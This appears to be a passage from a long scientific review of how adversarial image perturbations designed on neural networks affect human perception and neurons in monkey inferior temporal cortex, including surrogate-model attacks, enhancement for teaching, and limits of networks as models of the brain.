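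Gaziv and colleagues use "wormholes" to mean small changes that can lead people to see almost any picture as a very different category. They don't claim that every picture has a wormhole to every category, or that the same wormholes work for everyone. Their rates pool the answers of many people, and some pictures had only two viewers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) examines differences between viewers more closely, using generated handwritten digits instead of altered photographs. The researchers made digits that networks place on the border between two classes, such as 3 and 5, and collected 123,000 answers from 246 people. They also designed digits to manipulate how people's answers differ.

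### Is a budget of 30 small?

Gaziv and colleagues chose a size of 30 because random noise that large hardly affects people. In their tests, it raised the error rate from 11.6% to 13.4%, a difference well within the uncertainty of the two figures. A change of size 30 is also less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs.

But a designed change can concentrate on the parts of the picture that matter, instead of spreading its norm thinly over all 150,528 pixel values as random noise does. A norm of 30 is enough to repaint about 4,800 pixels, nearly a tenth of the picture, by the same calculation as for the goldfinch that Tramèr and colleagues replaced with a pineapple at a norm of 19. Tsipras and colleagues, who had used the same nine categories, allowed a norm of 40 for their most striking pictures and said that changes this large can truly change the class.

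The budget is also ten times the norm of 3 used to train the best guide network. That training pushes the network to give the same answer for every image within 3 of a training photograph, but doesn't directly constrain its answers farther out. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that they had no guarantee the changes would work on people at such large budgets.

These changes are also fairly easy to see. At a norm of 30, the typical change per pixel value is well above the 8/255 that people usually detected in the experiment by Redgrave and Czajka. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports a pilot experiment in which people could not detect noise with a norm of 5, but even the best guide in the 2023 study needed a norm of about 9 to make people choose the target category 10% of the time. The 2023 study is therefore strong evidence that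 changes much smaller than the difference between two photographs can alter the category people report, but weak evidence that changes people can't notice can do so.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also give a reason why a good guide needs visible changes. They used networks to predict human brain scans and increased each perturbation until it changed the prediction by a fixed amount. Adversarially trained networks needed much larger changes than standard ones, but the changes made visual sense. Those meant to raise the predicted response of a face-selective area made pictures look more face-like, while changes from standard networks had no visible meaning. The researchers have not yet measured anyone's brain responses to these pictures.

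### Fooled, or reading an altered picture?

Suppose someone answers "fish" to a perturbed photograph of a dog. The answer is wrong about what was photographed, but it may be right about what the picture now shows.

Those who think people were fooled can point out that the perturbed picture is still about four times closer to the original than to a typical other photograph. People tolerate random changes of the same size, but with these changes most of them gave the wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance. Researchers usually score a network's answers against the original label, and Elsayed and colleagues scored their hurried viewers the same way. By that rule, the people in this experiment made errors. It would also be inconsistent to count the answer "fish" as an error for the second network but not for a person who saw the same picture.

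On the other view, the changes made the picture look like a fish, and people correctly recognised it. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier in much the same way to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and edit existing images. We wouldn't say that someone who recognises a generated dog has been fooled. Bartoldson and colleagues cite the 2023 results to support their view that attacks on very robust networks can produce invalid pictures, which no longer clearly show the original object. The disruption was also about as strong after 800 milliseconds as after 200, whereas a hasty misreading should fade with a longer look.

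The second reading seems more plausible for most of the successful pictures at a norm of 30, because little besides the file's history makes "dog" the better description. But then the second network's answer of "fish" isn't an error either, and standard robust accuracy for changes this large partly measures a network's failure to respond to real changes in the picture.

The experiment can't settle the matter because the researchers didn't ask people what else they saw. Someone who saw a dog with fins drawn into its fur might press the same button as someone who saw only a fish, since there was no button for "both" or "neither". When the researchers altered pictures toward two categories at once, such as frog and bird, people's answers often split between them, so at least some pictures visibly combined features of different animals. Asking people to describe the pictures in their own words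 would show how often they still saw the original object.

This dispute doesn't affect the comparison with the second network. At budgets where the network had changed its answer and people had not, the picture still showed the original object by the only standard available, so the network was wrong. People were more robust than the network to these pictures. But part of their advantage may come from the second network's close resemblance to the guide. A guide that resembled people as closely as this one resembles the second network might need a smaller perturbation to change people's answers.

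### Making a picture look more like itself

If these perturbations add real features of a category to an image, they should also make an object easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing photographs to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the correct class. The work extends the 2023 study but isn't an independent replication, because Gaziv and DiCarlo worked on both.

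In one experiment, 62 people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. They named 75% of the unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84% of those enhanced at an ℓ2 budget of 20. The gain was larger for difficult pictures. Three ordinary enhancement tools, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more, with average ℓ2 norms of 26 to 106. The network's score for the correct class also helped predict which unaltered pictures people would get right.

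The researchers then used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories: four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and benign or precancerous colon tissue. Training had eight blocks of 16 pictures, with feedback after every answer. The enhancement started at a budget of 8, halved with each block and was gone after the sixth. Over the same blocks, the pictures went from ones the network rated as easy to harder ones. The final test used 40 randomly chosen, unaltered pictures and gave no feedback.

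The full method raised the margin above chance by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. Training also took 20% to 23% less time for the same number of pictures. Talbot and colleagues tested the method's parts separately for moths and skin lesions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks.

| Pictures during training | Moths: test accuracy | Skin lesions: test accuracy |
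|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading out | 58% | 45% |
| The same enhanced pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| The same selection, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, and from easy to hard | 60% | 47% |

Enhancing pictures helped even without selecting easy ones, though for skin lesions the benefit largely disappeared when the order was shuffled. Combining enhancement with selection wasn't significantly more accurate than fading enhancement alone, so the largest percentages shouldn't all be attributed to the altered pixels.

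These results are relevant to the dispute because the correct answers, such as a moth's species, didn't depend on what viewers saw, and the test pictures were unaltered. People could only benefit if the enhanced pictures taught them something that was also true of ordinary ones. In one kind of moth, for instance, the network enlarged a distinctive spot on each wing. The results support the view that adversarially trained networks add meaningful features to pictures rather than exploit an arbitrary quirk of human vision.

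The network can also exaggerate those features. When allowed to make large changes, it turned varied benign moles into similar smooth blobs, which hides how different such moles can look. Most of the skin pictures showed pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement could also pass this bias on to learners.

### A good guide can still disagree with people

Reznik and colleagues argue that perturbations can transfer from adversarially trained networks to people even when the two only partly agree on the boundaries between categories. For each of their generated pictures, described earlier, one robust network gave high confidence to one class, such as "lion", and another network gave high confidence to a different class, such as "golden retriever". People had to choose between those two answers.

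Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other viewers matched a viewer's choice about 86% of the time. The four networks had to average 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a viewer, the other disagreed. But one network could have done noticeably better than its rivals, and none did. Agreement stayed near chance even on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

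This doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, which measured people's answers directly instead of inferring them from a network. The newer pictures came from an image generator rather than from small changes to photographs, and the networks had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. But the disagreement shows why a wormhole found in a network is only a prediction until it is tested on people. Across 17 further networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness and agreement with people, so the most robust network isn't necessarily the best guide to human weaknesses.

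## How easily can neurons in monkey visual cortex be perturbed?

The networks used to design the attacks on people had never been fitted to brain data. With electrodes in a monkey's IT cortex, researchers can fit a surrogate model to recorded neurons, use it to design an attack, and then test the attack on real neurons.

### Human faces that neurons treat as monkey faces

In *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried this on face patches, small regions of IT whose neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other things. They recorded from 22 neurons in one monkey and fitted a ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, to predict the neurons' responses. On pictures not used in the fitting, its predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.70 on average.

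They then altered photographs of 40 human faces, following the fitted network's gradient until the predicted responses of the 22 neurons to each photograph resembled the average response to monkey faces. The target was therefore a pattern of neural activity rather than a label.

The attacks came in ten strengths, which typically changed pixel values by 7 to 10 steps out of 255. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, that would be an ℓ2 norm of about 11 to 15. People usually noticed changes of 8/255 in the bird experiment by Redgrave and Czajka, so viewers could probably see that the strongest versions had been altered. Even so, two unaltered faces in the study typically differed about eight times as much as an original and its most heavily altered version.

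The researchers trained a linear classifier on neural responses to unaltered faces, then applied it to responses to the altered ones to see which category the neurons' activity indicated. They recorded from three monkeys, including the one that had supplied the data for the surrogate. Two more monkeys and a group of people saw each picture for a second and chose between "human" and "monkey". The table gives the results for the strongest attack.

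| What was tested | Errors on unaltered faces | Altered human faces classed as monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the monkey used for fitting | 2.6% | 32% |
| Neurons of a second monkey | 6.9% | 35% |
| Neurons of a third monkey | – | 38% |
| Choices of a fourth monkey | 5% | 56% |
| Choices of a fifth monkey | 6% | 46% |
| People's choices | 3% | 24% |

The attack also worked on animals whose neurons were not used to design it. Simpler changes had much less effect. In the monkey used for fitting, random noise of the same strength moved 3% of the faces into the monkey category, and blending in a real monkey face moved 7%. An ordinary attack on the ResNet-101, without the fitted neurons, moved none.

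That last comparison suggests that recordings from even 22 neurons can greatly improve a surrogate. But Yuan and colleagues also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels in the neural attack, and the formula they give for the ordinary attack has no such penalty. A smoother perturbation may well affect a brain more than fine-grained noise does, so some of the neural attack's advantage may not come from the recordings.

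With only two buttons, success rates of 46% and 56% could also mean that the monkeys were guessing. This is less likely because results for individual pictures varied widely instead of clustering around 50%. The neurons also still responded to the altered pictures as faces. A classifier trained to separate faces from other objects classified 98% of the altered pictures as faces, so the attack had not simply made them unrecognisable.

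The human figure of 24% comes from only four people. The researchers analysed 40 of the 73 people who finished the task, keeping those who had scored above 95% on unaltered faces, and each person saw only one strength of attack. The monkeys' choices also need some caution, because they appear in the 2020 version of the study but not in the 2022 revision, which reports only neural responses in monkeys and choices by people.

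The fifth monkey later went through something close to adversarial training. For a month, the researchers rewarded it for giving the original label to altered faces, and tested it weekly on altered faces it had not trained on. Its error rate on altered human faces fell from 48% to 27% after a week and to 10% after a month, compared with 5% on unaltered ones.

It isn't clear whether the monkey came to see the altered faces as human or learned that choosing the "human" side for monkey-like faces with a certain odd texture earns juice. The test pictures also came from the same surrogate as the training pictures. Nobody refitted the surrogate to the trained monkey and attacked again, as a tester would do with a defended network.

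### Smaller changes, one site at a time

Guo and colleagues looked for much smaller perturbations, and they aimed at one neural site at a time. To compare spikes from an electrode with the activations of a network unit, they needed a measure without units. Adversarial sensitivity provides one if we divide the largest possible change in the response by the amount the response normally varies between pictures:

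S(ε) = average over pictures x of [ max |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / s, where ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here r is the response averaged over repeated showings, and s measures the spread of responses to unaltered pictures. Suppose that s is 20 spikes a second for a site, and the worst perturbation within the budget typically changes the site's response by 10 spikes a second. The site's sensitivity is then 0.5. A network unit with an s of 3 whose activation typically changes by 1.5 would have the same sensitivity.

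For a network unit, PGD finds the maximum in this formula directly, or comes close. For a neural site, Guo and colleagues had to approach it through a surrogate, in a loop that took six days:

1. On the first day, they recorded the sites' responses to unaltered photographs.
2. Overnight, they fitted a network to these responses and ran PGD on it to design perturbations for each site.
3. On the next day, they showed the monkey the perturbed photographs and recorded the responses.
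4. They refitted the network using the new recordings, designed new perturbations and tested those on the following day.

The refitting matters because PGD searches for the picture with the most extreme predicted response, and some predictions are extreme only because the surrogate is wrong about the picture. Recordings from the failed attack can reveal these errors, which don't show up in recordings from the original photographs.

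The researchers also had to avoid mistaking noise for an effect. If they tried ten perturbations that did nothing and kept the one with the largest measured response, noise alone would make that response look about 1.5 standard errors too high. Taking the absolute value of a noisy difference causes a similar problem, because errors in either direction then count as an effect. Guo and colleagues chose an estimator that tends to understate the real change.

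### How sensitive were the sites?

By this measure, the 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The study's title says more cautiously that the trained networks "may already be as robust" as the neurons.

A small perturbation could make a picture that normally hardly affects a site drive it as strongly as the pictures it responds to most. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog, 2022) describes a site that had responded most to pictures of pressure gauges but came to respond most to pictures of dogs once the dogs had been slightly altered.

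The study gives inconsistent figures for how large a perturbation this takes. The main text puts the average ℓ2 norm slightly above 2.5, but a figure caption gives an average of 4.0 ± 1.6, and 2.5 for one example site. Both averages are small. A norm of 2.5 typically changes each pixel value by 1.6 steps out of 255, and a norm of 4 by 2.6 steps.

The 50 viewers who scored 51% at detecting a perturbation, barely better than guessing, were tested at a norm of 1. The test did not directly measure whether people notice perturbations with norms of 2.5 or 4, where preferences reversed. In the pilot experiment by McNeal and Ratan Murty, people missed noise with a norm of 5, which suggests that these larger perturbations can also go unnoticed, although visibility depends on the pattern as well as the norm.

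### Why the true sensitivity is probably higher

The comparison between network units and neural sites is unequal. Guo and colleagues attacked the network units with full knowledge of the network's weights, so the measured sensitivity should be close to the true maximum. They attacked the neural sites through an imperfect surrogate, so a site's measured sensitivity is only a lower bound.

The team's data suggest that the difference can be large. The measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, presumably because the surrogate had become better at finding the neurons' weaknesses, not because the neurons had become more fragile. If the team had stopped on the second day, they would have reported little more than a third of the final effect.

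The finding that sites are at least as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks is fairly secure, because a better attack could only make the sites look more sensitive. The tenfold gap between the sites and the standard network is much less secure, because one more improvement as large as the one between the second and sixth days would shrink it to less than fourfold.

The lower bound may also not hold for IT as a whole, because 21 sites are a tiny sample of its roughly 10 million neurons. Each site's signal may combine several neurons, and the pooled signal could be more or less sensitive than the individual neurons, depending on how similar their preferences are. The comparison also depends on the choice of network layer, and nobody knows exactly which layer corresponds to IT.

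### Can perception be steady if its neurons are not?

Guo and colleagues describe their result as an apparent paradox, because perception seems robust although the neurons it relies on are much more sensitive than people had expected. The sizes of the perturbations make the puzzle more concrete. Single sites reversed their preferences at norms of about 2.5 to 4. In the 2023 experiment on people, the best guide network needed a norm of about 9 before viewers chose the intended category even 10% of the time. (That network had not been fitted to anyone's brain, so a better attack on people might need less.)

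Guo and colleagues consider two explanations. The brain may correct for fragile neurons, either by combining signals from many of them or by further processing after IT. Or human perception may seem robust only because nobody has found the right perturbations.

Lonnqvist and colleagues reply that there is no paradox. They argue that one would arise only if IT used a sparse code for categories, in which a few neurons carry the information that an object is, say, a dog. Changing one of those neurons should then change what the monkey sees. They assume that the monkey was not fooled, and conclude that the code must be spread over many neurons.

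They add that robust single units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. A small made-up example shows why. Suppose that two neurons prefer dogs and two prefer cats, and that the brain subtracts the average response of the cat neurons from the average response of the dog neurons. A positive score means "dog". The monkey is looking at a dog:

| Spikes per picture | Dog neuron A | Dog neuron B | Cat neuron C | Cat neuron D | Score |
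|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C rises by 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| C and A both rise by 20 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Every neuron moves 8 the wrong way | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | −1 |

In the second row, cat neuron C fires five times as strongly as before, and more strongly than either dog neuron, but the answer is still "dog". In the third row, the same perturbation also excites dog neuron A, which cancels the effect of C and returns the score to its original value. In the last row, no neuron changes by half as much as C did, but the answer flips to "cat" because all the small changes push the score in the same direction.

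How much protection a large population gives depends on whether its neurons share weaknesses. For small changes, each neuron i responds to a perturbation δ by an amount gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is the neuron's gradient. If all the gradients have length g, the worst perturbation of size ε changes a single neuron by εg. Suppose that the brain averages N neurons. The average changes by at most

ε × ‖(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N‖

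If all the gradients point the same way, the worst perturbation moves the average by εg, as much as it could move a single neuron, so averaging doesn't help. If the gradients are all perpendicular, it moves the average by only εg/√N, which for 100 neurons is a tenth as much. A picture has 150,528 dimensions, enough for many neurons to be sensitive to different perturbations.

Real neurons with a common preference probably lie between these extremes. Neurons that all prefer dogs must respond to some of the same features, and averaging does not remove the part of their gradients that comes from those features. To change the average response, an attacker has to change those shared features, which may make the image look visibly less like a dog. This would fit the experiments in which effective attacks on people added recognisable features of the target category.

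The finding about single sites doesn't show that perception is fragile. Lonnqvist and colleagues go further and say that it implies nothing about the robustness of primate perception as a whole. But if perception is robust, the finding rules out the explanation that each IT neuron ignores small changes. The robustness must then come from how the brain combines or further processes these neurons' activity.

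Guo and colleagues' argument against a sparse code also assumes that the monkeys weren't fooled, but they didn't test what the monkeys saw. If the monkeys had been fooled, the argument would fail. The face experiment shows that this is plausible, at least for larger changes. Yuan and colleagues targeted the whole pattern of activity across 22 neurons, which is closer to the last row of the example than to the second, and changed monkeys' choices.

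Either way, Lonnqvist and colleagues recommend larger recordings and more tests of behaviour. If IT spreads its information over a large population of neurons, recordings from a few dozen sites reveal little about the code.

### Steering several sites at once

Attacks on one site at a time don't show what happens to neighbouring sites. In experiments published in 2025, Gaziv and colleagues tried to control small populations in three monkeys, usually about ten sites at a time. They used their surrogate to find perturbations that would move the population's response in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. For example, they might try to excite one site while keeping the other nine at their normal response to the photograph.

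Their surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On the first day, a monkey saw at least 10,000 photographs twice each, and overnight the researchers fitted the network to the neurons' responses. On the second day, they tested perturbations of photographs they had not used for fitting, typically showing each picture about 40 times.

They scored each perturbation by splitting the change in the population's activity, Δ, into two parts. If û is a list of numbers of length 1 that describes the chosen direction, and n is the number of sites, then

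intended effect = Δ·û  side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ·û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

Dividing by √(n − 1) makes the side effect comparable between populations of different sizes. Suppose the target site rises by 3 units and each of nine others rises by 1. The unwanted change has a length of √9 = 3, and dividing by √9 gives a side effect of 1, so the ratio is 3 to 1.

The researchers measured activity in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural pictures. About 4σ covers nearly the whole normal range. In one test with seven sites, they targeted three in turn and raised their activity by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ. The first site fired at 54 to 294 spikes a second in response to natural pictures, and at an average of 514 in response to perturbed pictures. The third reached an average of 152, just inside its natural range of 27 to 164. Activity at sites that were not the target changed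 little.

In four further experiments, the researchers targeted combinations of up to five sites. The intended effect averaged 2.7σ and was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. When they averaged the changes over all the pictures before calculating the ratio, it rose to 4.9, because the side effects differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled. A later brain area that combines input over a second or two might therefore receive a cleaner signal than any single picture produces.

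These averages may overstate how well the method works. In three of the four experiments, eight of the ten target directions were selected because the surrogate predicted that they would be the easiest to reach. The surrogate also predicted that no fixed pattern would work for every photograph, so each one needed its own perturbation.

Still, steering sites separately would be impossible if they all had the same gradient. The results therefore support the idea that gradients differ between sites, which is one condition for a population to be more robust than its members. But a method that can push ten sites in a chosen direction might also be able to push them in the direction the brain uses to recognise a dog. Nobody knows whether this would work for the much larger population that recognition depends on.

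The measured effects are again lower bounds. To test how much precision is lost in fitting, the team replaced the monkey with units from the surrogate's own network, so that the underlying model was exactly right. Even with as much fitting data as all of ImageNet, perturbations were about five times less precise than predicted. Real monkeys also differ from the network in ways the simulation left out.

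Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, and suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, it may be possible to change neurons' activity a great deal without changing what the animal sees. But they judged the pictures by eye rather than testing viewers, and their method penalised side effects on other neurons without limiting the ℓ2 size of the change to the picture. We therefore can't place the results on the same scale as those of Guo and colleagues, or tell whether the monkeys saw anything unusual.

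### Does altered IT activity change what a monkey reports?

Experiments that stimulate the cortex show that directly changing activity in IT can affect perception, so the brain does not correct every disturbance there. *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes an epilepsy patient with electrodes over a region that responds to faces. When doctors stimulated this region, the patient saw faces superimposed on whatever object was in view.

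Monkeys can also notice such disturbances. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, researchers used optogenetics, a technique that activates neurons with light, in the IT cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys learned to report whether the neurons had been stimulated while they looked at a picture. The light came on for 150 milliseconds in half of the trials, but the picture changed briefly in every trial, so noticing a change was not enough to answer correctly. Earlier results from the same team suggest that the monkeys rely on something they see during the stimulation.

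Detecting a disturbance is different from mistaking one object for another. Mehrer and colleagues came closer to testing for such mistakes by trying to push monkeys' choices in a predicted direction. They implanted electrodes in the IT cortex of two monkeys and used an image generator to make sequences of seven gradually changing pictures. They designed each sequence to steadily raise or lower the activity of one site.

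In each trial, a monkey saw one picture from the sequence for 200 milliseconds and then chose which of the two extremes the picture resembled more. In half of the trials, a weak current through one electrode excited the tissue around that site while the brain was processing the picture. If IT activity guides the choice, the current should make the monkey favour one extreme.

The team chose the sites and sequences using networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, where neighbouring units have similar preferences. This let them simulate how a current would spread and predict how much it would shift the choices. They ran two experiments:

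| | Correlation between predicted and real shifts | Overall shift in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first monkey | 0.58 (p = 0.024) | Not significant |
| Experiment 2, first monkey | 0.09 (p = 0.8) | Significant (p = 0.043) |
| Experiment 1, second monkey | 0.53 (p = 0.019) | Not significant |

A successful method should produce a reliable shift, and its model should predict which stimulation will have more effect. Neither experiment showed both. In the first, the model predicted which stimulation would have more effect, but there was no reliable shift overall. The second produced a shift, but the model couldn't predict where it would be larger. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge these mixed results and the lack of a control with randomly chosen sites and pictures. The second monkey could not take part again because its electrodes had deteriorated too much.

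The study is therefore weak evidence that changing activity at one place in IT can change a choice between two similar pictures. The task also made an effect easier to find, because the pictures in the middle of a sequence are ambiguous and a slight influence can decide the answer, as in the paired comparisons with people. The answer for a clear photograph of a dog would be harder to change.

Electrical stimulation also differs from an adversarial example in how it affects neurons. A current excites many neighbouring neurons together, whatever the picture shows. An image perturbation designed for one site acts through the retina and all the earlier visual areas, and may excite some neurons near that site while quieting others. Evidence that stimulation affects perception therefore doesn't show that the small changes in IT produced by a perturbed photograph would do so.

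### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has yet measured IT neurons and choices in the same animals under perturbations too small to notice. Yuan and colleagues measured neurons and choices in different monkeys and used larger perturbations. Guo and colleagues used small perturbations but recorded no choices. McNeal and Ratan Murty note that nobody knows how targeted perturbations that people can't see affect the responses measured in a human brain scan.

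In a direct test, researchers would record from a monkey's IT cortex while the animal identified objects. They would fit a surrogate model to those recordings and use it to design two kinds of perturbation with equal ℓ2 norms, say between 1 and 5. One kind would change the activity at a single site as much as possible, and the other would push the combined activity of all the recorded sites towards a wrong category. Flipped versions of both would control for the effect of noise.

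If the single-site attack changed its target's activity while the monkey kept naming the object correctly, we would know that perception can remain steady despite a large change in one neuron. If the attack on the combined activity changed the monkey's answers at the same norm, spreading information across many neurons would offer less protection than Lonnqvist and colleagues' reply might suggest. If that attack changed the recorded activity but not the answers, the result would be harder to interpret, because the millions of unrecorded neurons might not have changed in the same way.

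The number of trials would be manageable. Detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standards would take about 435 trials with altered pictures and as many with flipped ones. Yuan and colleagues kept altered pictures to 5% of trials so that the monkeys wouldn't develop a special strategy for them. If altered and flipped pictures together made up 5% of trials, one comparison would take about 17,400 trials, or 9 to 18 days for a monkey that completes 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Each additional budget or type of attack would require about as many more, and the surrogate would have to keep matching the recorded neurons throughout.

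## How far can networks be trusted as surrogates for the brain?

Every attack on a brain described so far used a network to design the pictures, so its success depended on how well the network's gradient matched the brain's. Suppose that a neuron's true gradient is g, and that the surrogate's gradient points in a direction at an angle θ to it. An attacker who spends the whole budget ε along the surrogate's gradient changes the neuron's response, for small changes, by

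ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

A perfect surrogate has a cosine of 1 and produces the largest possible change in the neuron's response. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 produces only a tenth of that change, and an experimenter who mistakes this for the largest possible change will conclude that the neuron is ten times as robust as it is. Poor surrogates therefore make brains look too robust. Researchers can't measure the cosine directly because they don't know g, so they have to judge surrogates by indirect tests.

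### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Researchers usually test a network as a surrogate for the brain by fitting it to recorded brain responses and checking how well it predicts responses to new photographs. This test no longer separates good networks from bad ones very well. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of networks predict responses in high-level visual cortex about equally well, with correlations within 0.1 of each other.

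Networks that predict equally well can have very different gradients. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this using a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight and adds up the results. To predict well, the model only has to get this sum right for pictures that actually occur. An attacker follows the gradient, changing each feature in proportion to its weight, including features for fine detail that vary little from one photograph to the next. Errors in the weights of these fine-detail features hardly affect predictions, so fitting the model does little to correct them.

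For example, suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, with a weight of 1, and this feature has a standard deviation of 10 across photographs. A fine feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the fitted model wrongly gives it a weight of 3. If the two features vary independently, the model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.999. But when an attacker makes a change of size 1 along the model's weights, the model predicts a rise of 3.2, while the neuron's response rises by only 0.32. The best change of the same size would have raised the response by 1.

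Prince and colleagues tested for this problem in the face patches of two monkeys. They fitted a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one to each site's responses to 800 photographs, and at many sites both networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. For the five most reliable sites, they used each network to alter ten photographs, making 11 versions of each to raise or lower the site's firing in steps. The next day they showed these pictures to the monkey. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and actual responses.

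| | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The researchers also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. The neurons fired as the adversarially trained network predicted. Pictures that only the standard network predicted would excite the neurons reduced their firing instead (Wang, 2025, *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*). The features that only the standard network used seem to have been mostly spurious.

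A larger experiment covered five monkeys, ten networks and three visual areas (V3, V4 and IT). Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports that all the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but an adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer controlled the neurons most consistently. Reznik and colleagues describe the same advantage, citing *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, a preprint that Prince and colleagues posted on bioRxiv in August 2026.

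Wang, Prince and colleagues add two findings that are useful to an attacker. Networks whose pictures failed to control neurons tended to produce very fine patterns, which affected the neurons less. Some of these networks could still predict which pictures designed on other networks would work, so a network that is poor for designing an attack can still be useful for choosing among finished pictures.

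These experiments are the best evidence that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates for neurons, because the experiments test the networks' gradients as well as their predictions. But a correlation measures how consistently firing followed the intended steps, not how much it changed. A site that changes by one spike per step can have as high a correlation as one that changes by ten. We therefore can't convert the correlation of 0.855 into a cosine or use it to estimate how much of the maximum effect an attack would reach.

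### Images that a network can't tell apart

A surrogate can respond to changes that the brain ignores, which wastes the attacker's budget. It can also miss changes that the brain responds to, so the attacker never tries them. The second problem is harder to notice because an untried attack produces no failed result.

One way to look for such blind spots is to make model metamers, images that produce the same activations in a network as a natural image does. The researcher starts from noise, x′, and follows the gradient to reduce

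‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

where x is the natural image and h gives the activations of a chosen layer. Once the activations match, all the later layers match too, and the network gives both images the same label.

Any system that recognises a dog in different poses has to discard some information, so having metamers is not in itself a fault. ResNet-50, for example, summarises a picture in 2,048 numbers before it computes the class scores. If that summary were a linear function of the 150,528 pixel values, a picture could change along at least 148,480 independent directions without changing the summary. A network's metamers of a dog do count against it as a surrogate for the brain if people don't see a dog in them.

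In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested image and sound networks using metamers, synthetic stimuli that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of standard networks at all. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable but did not remove the gap between people and networks, and a network's robustness did not by itself predict how recognisable its metamers were.

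Other networks also had trouble recognising the metamers that people failed to recognise, so many of the blind spots must be peculiar to one network rather than required by the task. This is a reason to design attacks on several networks at once, since a change that doesn't affect one may affect another. Doing so doesn't help with blind spots that all the networks share.

### Are adversarially trained networks more like brains in general?

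The evidence is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1, the first stage of visual cortex, better than standard networks do, for both architectures tested.

Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, found a similar advantage using human brain scans. They trained a simple decoder to predict CLIP's summary of a photograph from a brain scan of a person looking at it, then used the prediction to pick out the photograph from a set. When they replaced CLIP with an adversarially trained version and kept the decoder and its training the same, the share of correct first choices rose by up to 13% relative to standard CLIP. A comparison that used no decoder, based on which photographs produce similar activity, also favoured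 the robust versions. This suggests that the advantage doesn't arise only because robust summaries are easier to predict from noisy scans.

Other results give reason for doubt. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that models that predict human brain scans are highly vulnerable to small perturbations. Adversarial training made these models more robust but worse at predicting brain activity. An experimenter who picks the surrogate that best predicts brain activity could therefore get a less useful gradient.

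Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested whether the same pictures are ambiguous for brains and networks. They used the responses of 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two monkeys to 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in the neurons' activity that best separates the two and measured where each picture falls along it. They did the same for the second-to-last layer of each network. If a brain and a network correlate strongly on this measure, the cars that are represented as most similar to planes in one tend to be the same in the other.

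| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another, but no more similar to the monkeys. If a transfer attack designed on one adversarially trained network also fools a second, the two may therefore share a quirk that no brain has.

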